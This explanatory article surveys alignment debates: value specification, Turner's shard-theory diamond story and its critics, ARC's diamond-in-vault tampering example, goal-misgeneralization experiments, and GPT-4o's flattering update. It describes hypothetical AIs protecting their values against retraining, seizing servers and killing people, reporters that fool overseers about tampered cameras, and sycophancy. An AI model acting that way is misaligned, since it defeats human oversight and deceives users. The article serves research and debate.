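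Soares then denied that ordinary people can do it, at least directly. He suspected that some people could build a wonderful future if engineers copied their minds onto computers and let them reflect for long enough. But he expected a bad result if engineers used the best neuroscience to identify what they took to be the concept of value in a person's brain, then built a powerful optimizer to pursue it. An extracted concept lacks a deliberating person's ability to notice mistakes and change course. Soares favoured directing the machine toward the outcome of careful human reflection, and warned that using a model's imitation of that reflection would let small errors grow large.

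Barnett fairly objected to this standard. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* had described the problem as capturing all the judgements that "you would make", which are ordinary ones, such as preferring an unburned mother to a burned one. He asked Soares to name something in this area that people could do but models wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to think of pointing a machine at human reflection. He admitted that this tested the ability in question only tangentially.

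An average score on moral questions would not settle the matter for either of them. Suppose a model judges 99.9% of a million possible plans correctly. That is better than most people would do, but it leaves 1,000 plans misjudged, and a maximizer picks whichever plan scores highest. If the model wildly overestimates one plan, the maximizer will pick that plan. If the errors are all small, the plan it picks may be good.

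### What the early texts support

Barnett is right that MIRI presented specifying values as a serious problem in itself. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* has a section called "Value Specification", separate from its section on error-tolerant agents. In his 2017 talk, Soares drew one arrow to the broom's objective and another to the process that maximizes it. He said that most of the critical work was in designing a way to learn values and making sure that the process was correctly connected to the result.

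MIRI's researchers are right that they also warned about motivation. Soares's paper on value learning supports both sides. In the abstract, Soares warns that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act as they intended. Elsewhere, he warns that it would be hard to extract preferences safely from a model of a person. In 2017 MIRI compared a machine that understands its designers' intentions but doesn't act on them to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and feel no urge to give up contraceptives.

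Still, a good deal of what MIRI published shows that it worried about more than motivation. The emphasis did shift, which is reasonable when one part of a problem starts to look easier, but Barnett was entitled to ask people to acknowledge the shift.

By a definition that Barnett himself quotes, language models have left much of the specification problem unsolved. Under that definition, a solution is a function that takes a complete, purely physical description of the universe and returns its value. GPT-4 takes a description in English, in which somebody has already divided the world into mothers, buildings and ambulances. A diamond maximizer with a quantum world model has no such description to give it. Something still has to translate the maximizer's model into words, and that was the step that could go wrong in the Game of Life example. A language model that reasons in words avoids some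 of this difficulty, as long as the words accurately reflect the information it has.

### The dispute since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and this version hardly depends on hand-written goals. They describe modern AI as grown, not crafted, and argue that training gives a network drives that produced good scores, without making it want what its trainers want. They again compare training to evolution. People evolved a taste for sweetness when sweet food supplied energy, and then invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost none.

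Soares had earlier said that he doesn't expect the first powerful AIs to be neatly organized around a single objective. He expects a tangled mess that sorts itself out over time in ways its makers can't predict, and he used the diamond maximizer as an example of how hard it is to aim such a mind at anything at all. The artefact objection has little force against this version, which doesn't assume that anyone wrote a rule for counting atoms. But the diamond agent's failure did depend on such a rule, so this version has to be supported by evidence about training instead.

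Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, made that demand in a reply in November 2025. They argued that the book's theory is unfalsifiable, because bad behavior by current models would confirm it, while good behavior could be explained by the models' weakness, with disaster still to come. This is a defect in an argument for near-certainty, but it doesn't show that the theory is false, since the smile maximizer with a one-in-a-billion chance of seizing control would also behave well for the time being. Researchers can test parts of the theory before any disaster by training networks on goals they chose and checking what the networks pursue in new situations.

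Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is a practical example of the approach Barnett had in mind. The document, which Anthropic uses in training, replaced a list of standalone principles with ordinary-language explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A word like "harm" in the document means whatever the network learned from the enormous amount of human writing that uses it, so nobody at Anthropic had to define it in terms of atoms or memory registers.

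That removes one part of Bensinger's 2013 argument. His programmers could not write "adopt better values" because their seed AI did not understand the words, but Claude understands them very well. His other point still holds, because a network can understand a document without adopting its values, and any influence the constitution has on Claude's goals comes through training. Anthropic accepts that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, so the constitution directs Claude to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight when aims conflict.

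Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that an AI's values should include concepts such as accepting correction and having a low impact, but that the training data wouldn't contain them because people don't hold those values themselves. A critic replied that people write about such concepts all the time. The critic was right about the concepts, since Anthropic was able to explain one in plain English. But human writing contains fewer examples of someone wholeheartedly accepting correction from less capable people, so a network has less to imitate.

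### Where the two sides expect different things

Much of the argument about who predicted what could end without changing anyone's view of the risk. The remaining disagreement is about three factual questions.

- **What does training instil?** Barnett and Pope expect that rewarding good behaviour will usually produce something close to the intended goal, especially in a network that already has the right concept. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a collection of drives that matched the goal only in training.

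- **Do learned concepts survive extreme search?** A concept of happiness may agree with human judgement on every case that people have considered and still give its highest score to something horrible. Soares thinks a powerful optimizer would find such cases. Barnett expects the remaining errors to shrink as models improve. Alex Turner's proposal for diamonds avoids relying on either forecast, by describing an agent that doesn't search for the most extreme example.

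- **Do learned goals survive changes of representation?** The artefact objection assumes that a goal moves along with the agent's other beliefs. In a trained network, the goal could stay behind.

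## The case that an agent drawn to typical diamonds needs no exact definition

Alex Turner's diamond proposal uses neither a written definition nor a maximizer. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* tells the story of a single AI, from the start of its training until it controls the world and fills it with diamonds. Nobody has tried the plan. Turner made up many of the details, partly to be concrete and partly to show the limits of his knowledge. He didn't expect advanced AI to arrive this way, and thought language models were a more likely route than a robot trained with rewards.

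The story sets human values aside, so the outcome counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it then makes lots of diamonds and not some worthless substitute. The AI may also spend resources on other things. In December 2022 Turner added a note stressing that he wasn't trying to get a diamond maximizer, because training an agent to settle on maximizing one such quantity seemed to him "extremely hard and anti-natural". The equivalent for human values would be an AI that has really helping people as one of its goals.

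### Shards

The story uses the vocabulary of shard theory, which Turner and Quintin Pope helped to develop. The article *Shard Theory* defines shards as computations in a brain or an artificial network that activate in certain contexts and steer behaviour. When a shard leads to a reward, its circuits grow stronger, so it is more likely to activate in similar situations.

Turner's example is a baby who likes juice. At first she has only a reflex to grab juice she sees in front of her. Later she develops a crude world model that can represent juice behind her. If she happens to turn around, sees the juice and drinks it, the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. She gradually learns to turn around for juice she can't see, so a reflex has become connected to her beliefs.

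Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asked whether superhuman AI would look like ruthless, coherent optimization or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires". Turner's AI starts as a mishmash and becomes much more coherent.

### Teaching a robot to approach diamonds

The AI begins as a large network that learns to predict many kinds of data. It then learns to imitate people, first in simulations and later as a robot in the real world. The training material contains more about diamonds than usual, including examples of people walking towards diamonds because they want them. Turner expects the network to acquire a humanlike concept of diamond at this stage, before it has received any rewards.

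Engineers then reward the robot for approaching diamonds that it can see. They use a policy gradient method, which in its basic form changes the network's weights after each action as follows:

change in weights ∝ R × ∇ log π(action | situation)

R is the reward, π is the probability the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. If the network already has a pattern of activity that represents a nearby diamond, a small change to the weights can connect that pattern to walking forwards, so Turner expects this connection to form early.

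"Go to gems" and "go to shiny objects" would earn the same rewards, so the engineers swap in other things:

| In front of the robot | Reward for approaching |
|---|---|
| A diamond | Positive |
| A sapphire | Negative |
| A white, shiny object that isn't a diamond | Negative |
| A small object that isn't a diamond | Negative |
| Five chairs | Negative |
| Nothing | None |

The sapphire is there to discourage the robot from learning "go to gems", and the white object to discourage "go to shiny objects". These trials come early, before the robot knows about its training, so that it can't avoid sapphires merely to keep the engineers from changing its values. Turner also suggests checking which features a diamond activates inside the network and designing trials that the robot can get right only by relying on the diamond feature. Charles Foster suggested putting a written label under each diamond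 to activate the concept more strongly, but that seems risky because the robot might learn to approach labels.

### Why purity and isotopes need not matter

The result is roughly the rule "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". The more strongly the AI's diamond concept is active, the more the rule favours approaching, so typical diamonds attract the AI most. Turner argues that if the same shard still governs the AI's behaviour when it is much more intelligent, the AI will steer towards futures containing typical diamonds, without anyone having specified a purity or a molecular arrangement. He points out that some people also come to love diamonds without an exact definition.

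Whether a borderline case such as a carbon-14 crystal counts as a diamond can determine what a maximizer fills the universe with. Turner's robot also has a boundary, but a vague one. It may pick up a carbon-14 crystal or walk past it, but it will keep approaching ordinary diamonds either way.

Something artificial might activate the AI's diamond concept more strongly than any real diamond does, but Turner argues that the AI wouldn't look for it. He draws an analogy with wanting to see his friends. If he searched for the plan that would most convince his future self that he was with them, he predicts that he would end up daydreaming. He doesn't start the search because he wants to see his friends. Similarly, an AI that understood its diamond concept well enough to look for flaws in it would also see that exploiting them produces no diamonds.

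One commenter wasn't convinced that this differs from ordinary careful thought. A charitable person might predict that thinking much harder about how to do good would lead to a life of philosophy or to some bizarre scheme, and might refuse to think harder for the same reason. Turner replied that thinking hard remains different from searching for inputs that fool you, however far you take either. The analogy supports him when the agent can foresee being fooled. It supports him less when the agent sincerely searches for diamonds and comes across a convincing mistake. Experiments on how learned concepts behave under strong search are more relevant to that case.

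### Why the concept might last

The tasks then become harder, progressing to simulated chess and difficult mazes, and each one ends with a diamond and a reward. One reader wondered how the AI would stay motivated by diamonds while solving mazes. In the story, the AI probably realizes at the start of a maze that there is a diamond at the end, so the reward strengthens its diamond shard along with a new maze-solving shard. All the tasks involve diamonds but only some involve mazes, so Turner expects the diamond shard to gain the most.

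Turner expects the same process to keep the diamond concept from being replaced. The AI keeps forming more advanced concepts, some of which may be alien to people. But as long as the diamond concept guides successful decisions, the rewards keep strengthening it, which he says gives it "job security".

For example, suppose a network chooses between two actions by giving one of them a score, and let π be the probability that it chooses that action. A reward of 1 for the action raises its score in proportion to 1 − π, which is 0.5 when π is 0.5 but only 0.01 when π is 0.99. A rival concept that appears after the old one has raised π to 0.99 therefore gets a fiftieth of the reinforcement it would have had when π was 0.5.

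The protection is weaker in hard tasks. An AI that wins half its chess games still has a lot to learn, and rewards will reinforce whatever separates winning moves from losing ones. The AI may try harder if it knows the winner gets a diamond, but it still has to learn which moves win.

Another commenter doubted that early lessons would matter so much in very large networks, which might behave more like an ideal reasoner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the evidence. The commenter also thought it too good to be true that departures from ideal learning would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner answered that this isn't a reason for the plan to fail, and that some people's learning seems to have the same useful property. That is a fair reply to the second doubt, but it doesn't settle how large networks behave.

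### An agent that protects its own values

As the AI learns to predict its surroundings, it also has to predict itself. Turner compares the AI to someone who wants pretzels only when they are close by. If he doesn't know this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he can walk past a bag of pretzels and leave the house without eating any.

Eventually the AI understands that training changes what it wants. If it still cares mainly about diamonds, it can see that losing this concern would lead to fewer diamonds, so it tries to prevent the loss. Unlike human engineers, it can test a change on a copy of itself and go back to an earlier version if the change turns out badly. By this point it also has a strong power-seeking shard and weaker ones for human approval and for reward. It waits until it can win, then takes over the world's servers and kills everyone.

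The AI's shards still conflict with each other. For example, it might stop to look at some nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere, when it could have secured the distant ones first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. Turner expects it to remove such conflicts by modifying itself until its shards agree on one stable utility function. He calls this a "values handshake".

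The questions about definitions then return, because a utility function has to assign some value to a universe full of carbon-14 crystals. The training even encourages the AI to care about quantity. Engineers penalize it for choosing two guaranteed diamonds and reward it for choosing a 50% chance of five, which yields 2.5 on average.

In a discussion with the researcher Wei Dai, Turner accepted that many agents made of shards would end up maximizing expected utility, but he thought they would choose a utility function that served what they already cared about. An agent that cared about dogs and diamonds would reject a function if it foresaw that maximizing it would fill half the universe with squiggles that barely counted as dogs. Dai asked what would happen if the shards made a mistake, or if competition forced them to become optimizers before they were ready. Turner's argument covers bad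 results that the agent foresees, but the original thought experiments are mostly about results that nobody foresaw.

Turner left another problem open. An AI that has always believed it is a robot might discover that it is a program spread across a server farm. It isn't clear what being near a diamond would then mean, or whether the shard that valued it would still become active. The AI might lose track of itself, much as AIXI-atomic lost track of diamonds when its physics changed. A desire for more diamonds to exist would probably survive the discovery more easily than a desire to be near them. Turner thought further work would resolve the problem.

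### Soares's objections and Turner's answers

Nate Soares responded on 13 October 2022. He argued first that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, engineers would have to give it tasks that require thought, and the rewards for those tasks would promote other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

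Turner replied that chess and mazes do require thought, and that the network would already have learned many skills by imitating people. Rewards might only need to rearrange those skills. He compared this to simple statistical formulas that outperform experts, who are often good at noticing what matters but bad at deciding how much weight to give it. He admitted that the method would need a lot of experience. He also didn't mind if the AI came to value understanding the world, since he had never required diamonds to be its only goal.

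Soares also expected the AI to pick up goals close to the intended one, such as goals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being near diamonds rather than having them exist. Turner asked why these would replace a diamond goal rather than accompany it. He agreed that this was one of the main ways his story could fail, but thought fairly simple measures could plausibly prevent it.

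Their sharpest disagreement was about reflection. Soares observed that many human values apply only in certain situations. Someone who couldn't bring himself to kill a hundred thousand people one at a time might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb. If he noticed the inconsistency, he might decide to care more about distant people or less about those in front of him. A weaker feeling can also outlast a stronger one. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet the unease may be what remains after reflection. Soares saw no argument that an AI with many shards would settle on diamonds, and he thought the best outcome by its final standards would probably be a universe full of something else.

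Turner answered that an agent whose decisions mainly depend on diamonds won't adopt a utility function that it expects to produce none. He thought the mockery might disappear because it directly opposes other strong values, such as kindness. A shard for diamonds and a shard for staples would compete only for resources, which they could divide, with one kind of comet going to diamonds and another to staples. He agreed that the subject needed much more serious work, perhaps including a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

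This is a good answer if a real diamond shard dominates when the AI starts to reflect, but Soares doubted that the AI would have one. If the dominant shard responds to glitter, an AI that protects its values will go on valuing glitter instead of diamonds. One commenter added that reflection might be controlled by the shards most closely involved in planning, such as a drive to do science or gain power. The AI might then treat its diamond shard as a person treats an urge to eat ice cream, as a fact about himself to plan around.

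Finally, Soares complained that Turner had changed the problem. The original challenge was to build an agent that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, even in an unrealistic model with unlimited computing power, because doing so would require learning how to aim a mind at a target. Training an AI around diamonds and hoping that some concern for diamonds survives wouldn't teach anyone that. Turner agreed that he hadn't solved the original problem, but said that MIRI shouldn't have chosen it. He pointed out that "use deep learning" is good advice for building a vision system, even though it doesn't explain how the finished system will work. They were partly judging the proposal by different standards, since a training recipe could produce diamonds without providing the theory Soares wanted.

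### Mistakes in the rewards

John Wentworth thought most pieces of the story were right, but that it had at least one fatal flaw. Turner had written that the presence of a diamond would perfectly separate rewarded approaches from penalized ones. But people make mistakes, and as with the button in Yudkowsky's strawberry example, a concept that matched the mistakes would earn more reward than the intended one. Pope replied that learners rarely work out the hidden process behind their rewards. Humans, for instance, learned about their reward circuits by studying neuroscience. Wentworth answered that the AI would only need to find some simple pattern in the errors.

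Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 early trials. Suppose there are 1,000, and in ten of them the engineers reward the robot for approaching a convincing fake. "Looks like a diamond" then fits all 1,000 rewards and penalties, while "diamond" fits 990. Wentworth expected a shard's weight to grow exponentially with the number of outcomes it fits. If each one doubles the weight, the lookalike shard is 2^10, or 1,024, times as strong as the diamond shard. Turner expected something closer to a linear relationship, which would make it only about 1% stronger.

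Wentworth later said that his argument didn't depend on exponential growth and that the lookalike could win in several other ways. Pope expected the AI to have many shards with slightly different ideas of what a diamond is. For example, the AI might prefer cut stones to rough ones because people do. Turner welcomed the variety because it raises the chance that at least one shard cares about the right thing. Wentworth objected that the shards' errors would probably be related, so a single plan could exploit them all. Turner changed "perfectly" to a weaker word but kept the rest of the argument.

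Wentworth also noticed that the training never rewards the AI for making a diamond. It might want only to be near diamonds, or even dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested rewarding it for the total amount of diamond in its environment. Turner said that engineers could add diamond-making to the tasks, though he thought a desire to make diamonds would probably emerge anyway. He noted that he liked the idea of building enormous structures around stars, even though nobody had ever rewarded him for doing that. Wentworth's change still looks like an easy improvement.

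### From habits to goals

Several readers thought shard theory left out the most important part. The commenter who had questioned the analogy with friends considered it an improvement on the two older pictures of an AI, as a bag of simple habits or as a fully rational agent. But the theory starts with habits like "if a diamond is near, approach it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, with little explanation of how the habits become such shards. The commenter suspected that Turner had left the old mystery unsolved and moved it inside the AI.

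Another critic said that shard theory wasn't a hypothesis, because many machine learning researchers already assumed that networks were sets of habits. The critic thought the interesting question was how simple habits combine into larger units that pursue goals. For example, a person's ordinary concern for others can develop into a strict utilitarian outlook.

Turner pointed to the baby and the juice. Once she can predict what her movements will do, rewards can strengthen a habit of choosing movements she expects to bring juice into view, which is a simple form of planning. Rewards also discourage her from turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult, so her shards must produce one plan. He describes the shards as bidding for plans, meaning each makes certain plans more likely. This is a plausible account of how planning begins, but it doesn't explain how shards could come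 to understand one another well enough to negotiate. Turner agreed that a substantial gap remained.

### What each side would need to see

Both sides expect a robot to approach diamonds in places that resemble its training, so that alone proves little. If Turner's early steps are right, researchers should also find a diamond representation inside the network that drives the robot's choices, and artificially activating it should make the robot behave as if a diamond were there. The robot should lose interest in convincing fakes once it discovers what they are, and the same representation should continue to guide its decisions as the tasks get harder. Soares would have the better case if researchers repeatedly found that networks were responding to glitter or nearness, or that training for general ability led them to pursue other things instead of diamonds.

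One commenter suggested training a million AIs with slightly different rewards and studying which ones came closest to valuing diamonds, but worried that the ones that seemed closest might just be better at deception. Turner thought that looking inside the networks early in training would make the comparison easier, because they wouldn't yet have learned enough to deceive anyone.

The argument about reflection is harder to test because it requires an agent that can understand and revise its own goals, and researchers would have to know beforehand what it valued. Turner's view would gain support if agents with a strong diamond shard and several weaker ones usually kept making diamonds after resolving conflicts between the shards. If small differences in how they resolved those conflicts led to very different final goals, that would support Soares's view. *What should we think about shard theory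 in light of chain-of-thought agents?* notes that models which reason in words now give researchers a better, though imperfect, view of how they make decisions. An agent's written reasoning might show other values outweighing its attraction to diamonds, provided that the reasoning reflected what actually drove its decisions.

Turner later said he got stuck and burned out before getting past the basics of shard theory. People who he thought didn't understand it had told him that everyone already knew it, or that they had invented it long ago. He turned to experiments, including one on a maze-solving network that he took as evidence for several goals active in different situations. MATS's *Team Shard*, a page about a research group at a training programme for alignment researchers, mostly lists new techniques for steering and training networks, but also invites theory-minded applicants to help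 formalize shard theory. Soares has continued to argue that training produces a tangle of drives, most prominently in his 2025 book with Yudkowsky.

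## Does training instil the intended goal or one that merely coincides with it?

Turner's robot learns what a diamond is before it gets any rewards. His plan then depends on the rewards training it to pursue diamonds, rather than something else that fits the rewards equally well. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), had already described how a similar step could go wrong, using an example that also involves a diamond.

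### The diamond in the vault

An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery that people can't operate. The AI's predictor takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage people would approve of. Many of its plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might stop a burglar, while another might let the burglar take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on its pedestal.

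People watching the two videos couldn't tell them apart. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. So the engineers want to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They add a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and any tampering is crude enough to notice.

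Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce, which correspond to the two methods in the Game of Life example. The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model and puts its location into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video.

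| What happens | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A burglar takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A burglar takes it and fakes the video perfectly | Safe, if anyone labels it | Gone | Safe |

Both reporters match every label in the simple cases, so they have the same training loss (the error that training reduces). Labelling some perfect fakes would make things worse, because people would mark them "safe" and the human simulator would then fit the data better than the other reporter. A labelling mistake in a simple case has the same effect.

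The smiley-face problem can arise even in a system that already has the right concept. The predictor represents where the diamond is, but the labels fit both "the diamond is safe" and "a person would think the diamond is safe", as Yudkowsky's labels fitted both "human smiles" and "smiling shapes". Soares makes the same point about happiness in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*.

More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on always having more sensors than the AI could fool. One idea that later earned an honourable mention in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that produce identical video, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera. A pure human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so engineers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers could also differ for reasons unrelated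 to the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious which reporter would result from training. They were looking for worst cases, so the vault example shows that a training method could fail, but not how often one does. Experiments on much simpler systems give some idea.

### Coins, keys and coloured lines

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning a goal that merely coincided with the intended one. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

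This is goal misgeneralization because the agent is competent. To make the idea precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid. Either the agent was heading for a particular square, or it was following fixed habits with no destination. When an agent kept going to the place where the goal used to be, the first explanation made its path millions of times more probable than the second did. When an agent had memorized a route and got stuck after starting somewhere new, fixed habits explained its path better. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, which is easy to write for a small grid but very hard for anything like the real world.

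Coin counts can overstate how well a misgeneralizing agent has learned the intended goal, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The extra 3.63 points could come entirely from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The CoinRun agent also learned two proxies. Its training method uses an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming. The actor learned something like "go right", and the critic learned something like "be at the end wall". The critic gave high values to scenes at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the player could walk through, the critic's estimate was highest just before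 the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times it got there.

In another game, the agent got rewards only for opening chests, and opening a chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the intended goal, and it earned good scores only as long as keys were scarce.

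It is easy to misdescribe what a trained agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained one to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line first. The natural conclusion is that it had learned to pursue colour more than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze, which cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. Within each batch, they changed only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains in. Most agents trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line, as before. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many chose the line, while others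 that differed only in their seed still chose the gem.

This happens because computers store separate red, green and blue values for each pixel. Yellow consists of red and green with no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either the red or the green values alone. Against a black background, a green line doesn't appear in the red values, so an agent that relies on red can detect only the gem, while one that relies on green can detect both objects. Either method works perfectly in training, and which one an agent learns is arbitrary.

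Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by offering agents a red line and a green line. An agent's choice between them accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. That is good evidence for their explanation, though other influences, perhaps including shape, could also matter. Oddly, of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

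An engineer listing possible proxies for "yellow line" would probably have included "yellow thing" and "line", but not "anything bright in the green channel". Carefully testing one agent would also have taught the engineer less about the next agent than they thought.

### Looking for the cheese inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these networks, which Langosco's group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

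The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Predicting that it would always go for the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of the three was the straight-line distance to the cheese. If the cheese is the same number of steps away in two mazes, the network is more likely to go for it in the maze where the straight-line distance is shorter.

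About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids. In 11 of them, high values mark the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in those 11 grids with activity recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. They could also often send the network past the real cheese to another part of the maze by setting the matching value, one of 32,768, to a high number.

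Turner's view of learning predicts this kind of result. The network had learned some of the intended goal and some of a proxy, so asking which of the two training had instilled would have been the wrong question.

However, the edits gave only partial control. The edited network didn't go to some targets, just as the original hadn't gone to some cheese. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also respond to its location. Because the network had learned about cheese from rewards alone, the experiment doesn't test Turner's more important claim, that a concept learned beforehand would be the one the rewards strengthen.

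### How many exceptions training needs

An obvious remedy is to train on some situations in which the intended goal and the proxy require different actions. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a coin in a random place. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent collect coins anywhere.

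Training can instil a proxy goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested three small maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In two of them, ordinary training kept producing agents that pursued the proxy until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, about 1% was enough.

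To see why rare exceptions can fail, suppose that a mouse gets a score of 1 for reaching the cheese, and that the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets nothing in the other 1%. Its average loss is:

0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Training rarely finds the best possible behaviour. If it can stop at any behaviour whose average score is within 0.01 of the best, it may produce the mouse that ignores cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that an agent that pursues the proxy can be an acceptable result whenever the share of exceptional levels is no bigger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

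They propose judging the agent by its worst level instead of its average one. For each level they define:

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in most mazes and 1 in the rare exceptions. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them, so the rare mazes soon make up much more of its training. In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will do well on any mixture of the available levels.

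In practice, every version of the method produced a mouse that went for the cheese in the corner game when 1% of levels were exceptions, while ordinary training failed. The most flexible adversary worked in all three games with as few as one exception in 100,000 levels, provided the researchers told it the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did badly in the game with keys and chests, worse than ordinary training.

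Such an adversary partly answers the worry that somebody would have to think of showing the machine a molecular smiley face. In one variation, the original levels contained no exceptions, but the adversary could create them by editing levels, and this prevented the failure. But the method assumes that the reward is correct in the exceptional cases. That is safe in a maze, where the software tracks what the mouse has reached. In the vault, a person supplies the label, and would mark a perfectly faked video "safe" even if the adversary found it.

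### Happy faces

Engineers could also have the machine learn both concepts, then ask people which one they meant. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces HappyFaces, a test for this idea built by Aligned AI, where Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman work on it. Each picture shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled pictures, the word is "HAPPY" on every smiling face and "SAD" on every unsmiling face.

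An ordinary network might well learn to read the word, which is more prominent than the expression. That would be right if the engineers wanted to extract text and wrong if they wanted to recognize emotions, but the labelled pictures don't show which they wanted.

The program also gets unlabelled pictures, and in some of these the word and the face conflict. It has to produce two classifiers, one for words and one for expressions, without being told which pictures conflict. A person can then choose between the classifiers by answering a single question about, say, a smiling face marked "SAD".

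The final test uses equal numbers of all four combinations of word and face. If both classifiers read the word, one will be right every time and the other half the time, for an average of 75%, so only higher scores are good evidence that they learned different features. When the word and face conflicted in 10% of the unlabelled pictures, Aligned AI's best method scored 92.5%.

Someone asked what would stop contestants from cropping each picture into a face and a piece of text, and was told that this would be cheating because it uses the programmer's knowledge of the features. Another reader observed that a customer buying a safety system would want it to contain as much of that knowledge as possible. Both points are right, but a programmer can crop the picture only after noticing that the word and the face might not match.

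Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) developed the approach further in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their method, ACE, trains several classifiers on the same labels, picks out the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those. One test used photographs of birds, in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. A classifier trained in the ordinary way identified 84.7% of the birds. With ACE, one classifier identified 92.8% of the birds and another 90.7% of the backgrounds. In the earlier *CoinRun* work, an ACE agent kept learning in the test levels, where it received no rewards, and turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

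Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on Diamond in a Vault, a benchmark in which a small language model has to distinguish real successes from cases where an agent has tampered with the measurements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing method scored 0.985, and ACE came within 0.01 of that without anyone labelling examples of tampering. In this benchmark the agent never tampers when the outcome is actually good, so when two classifiers disagree, the one that outputs "not safe" is right.

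That neatly avoids the problem of people who can't tell a fake from the real thing, but engineers have to know in advance which way the concepts will disagree. They also need a reasonable guess at how often the concepts disagree in the new situations, and unlabelled examples of those situations. For molecular smiley faces, the examples would have to include pictures of something nobody has built yet. The classifiers may also learn to disagree about some irrelevant feature.

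### Models trained on approval

The closest real counterpart to a machine rewarded with smiles is a language model trained on what its users like. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably flattering, and it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

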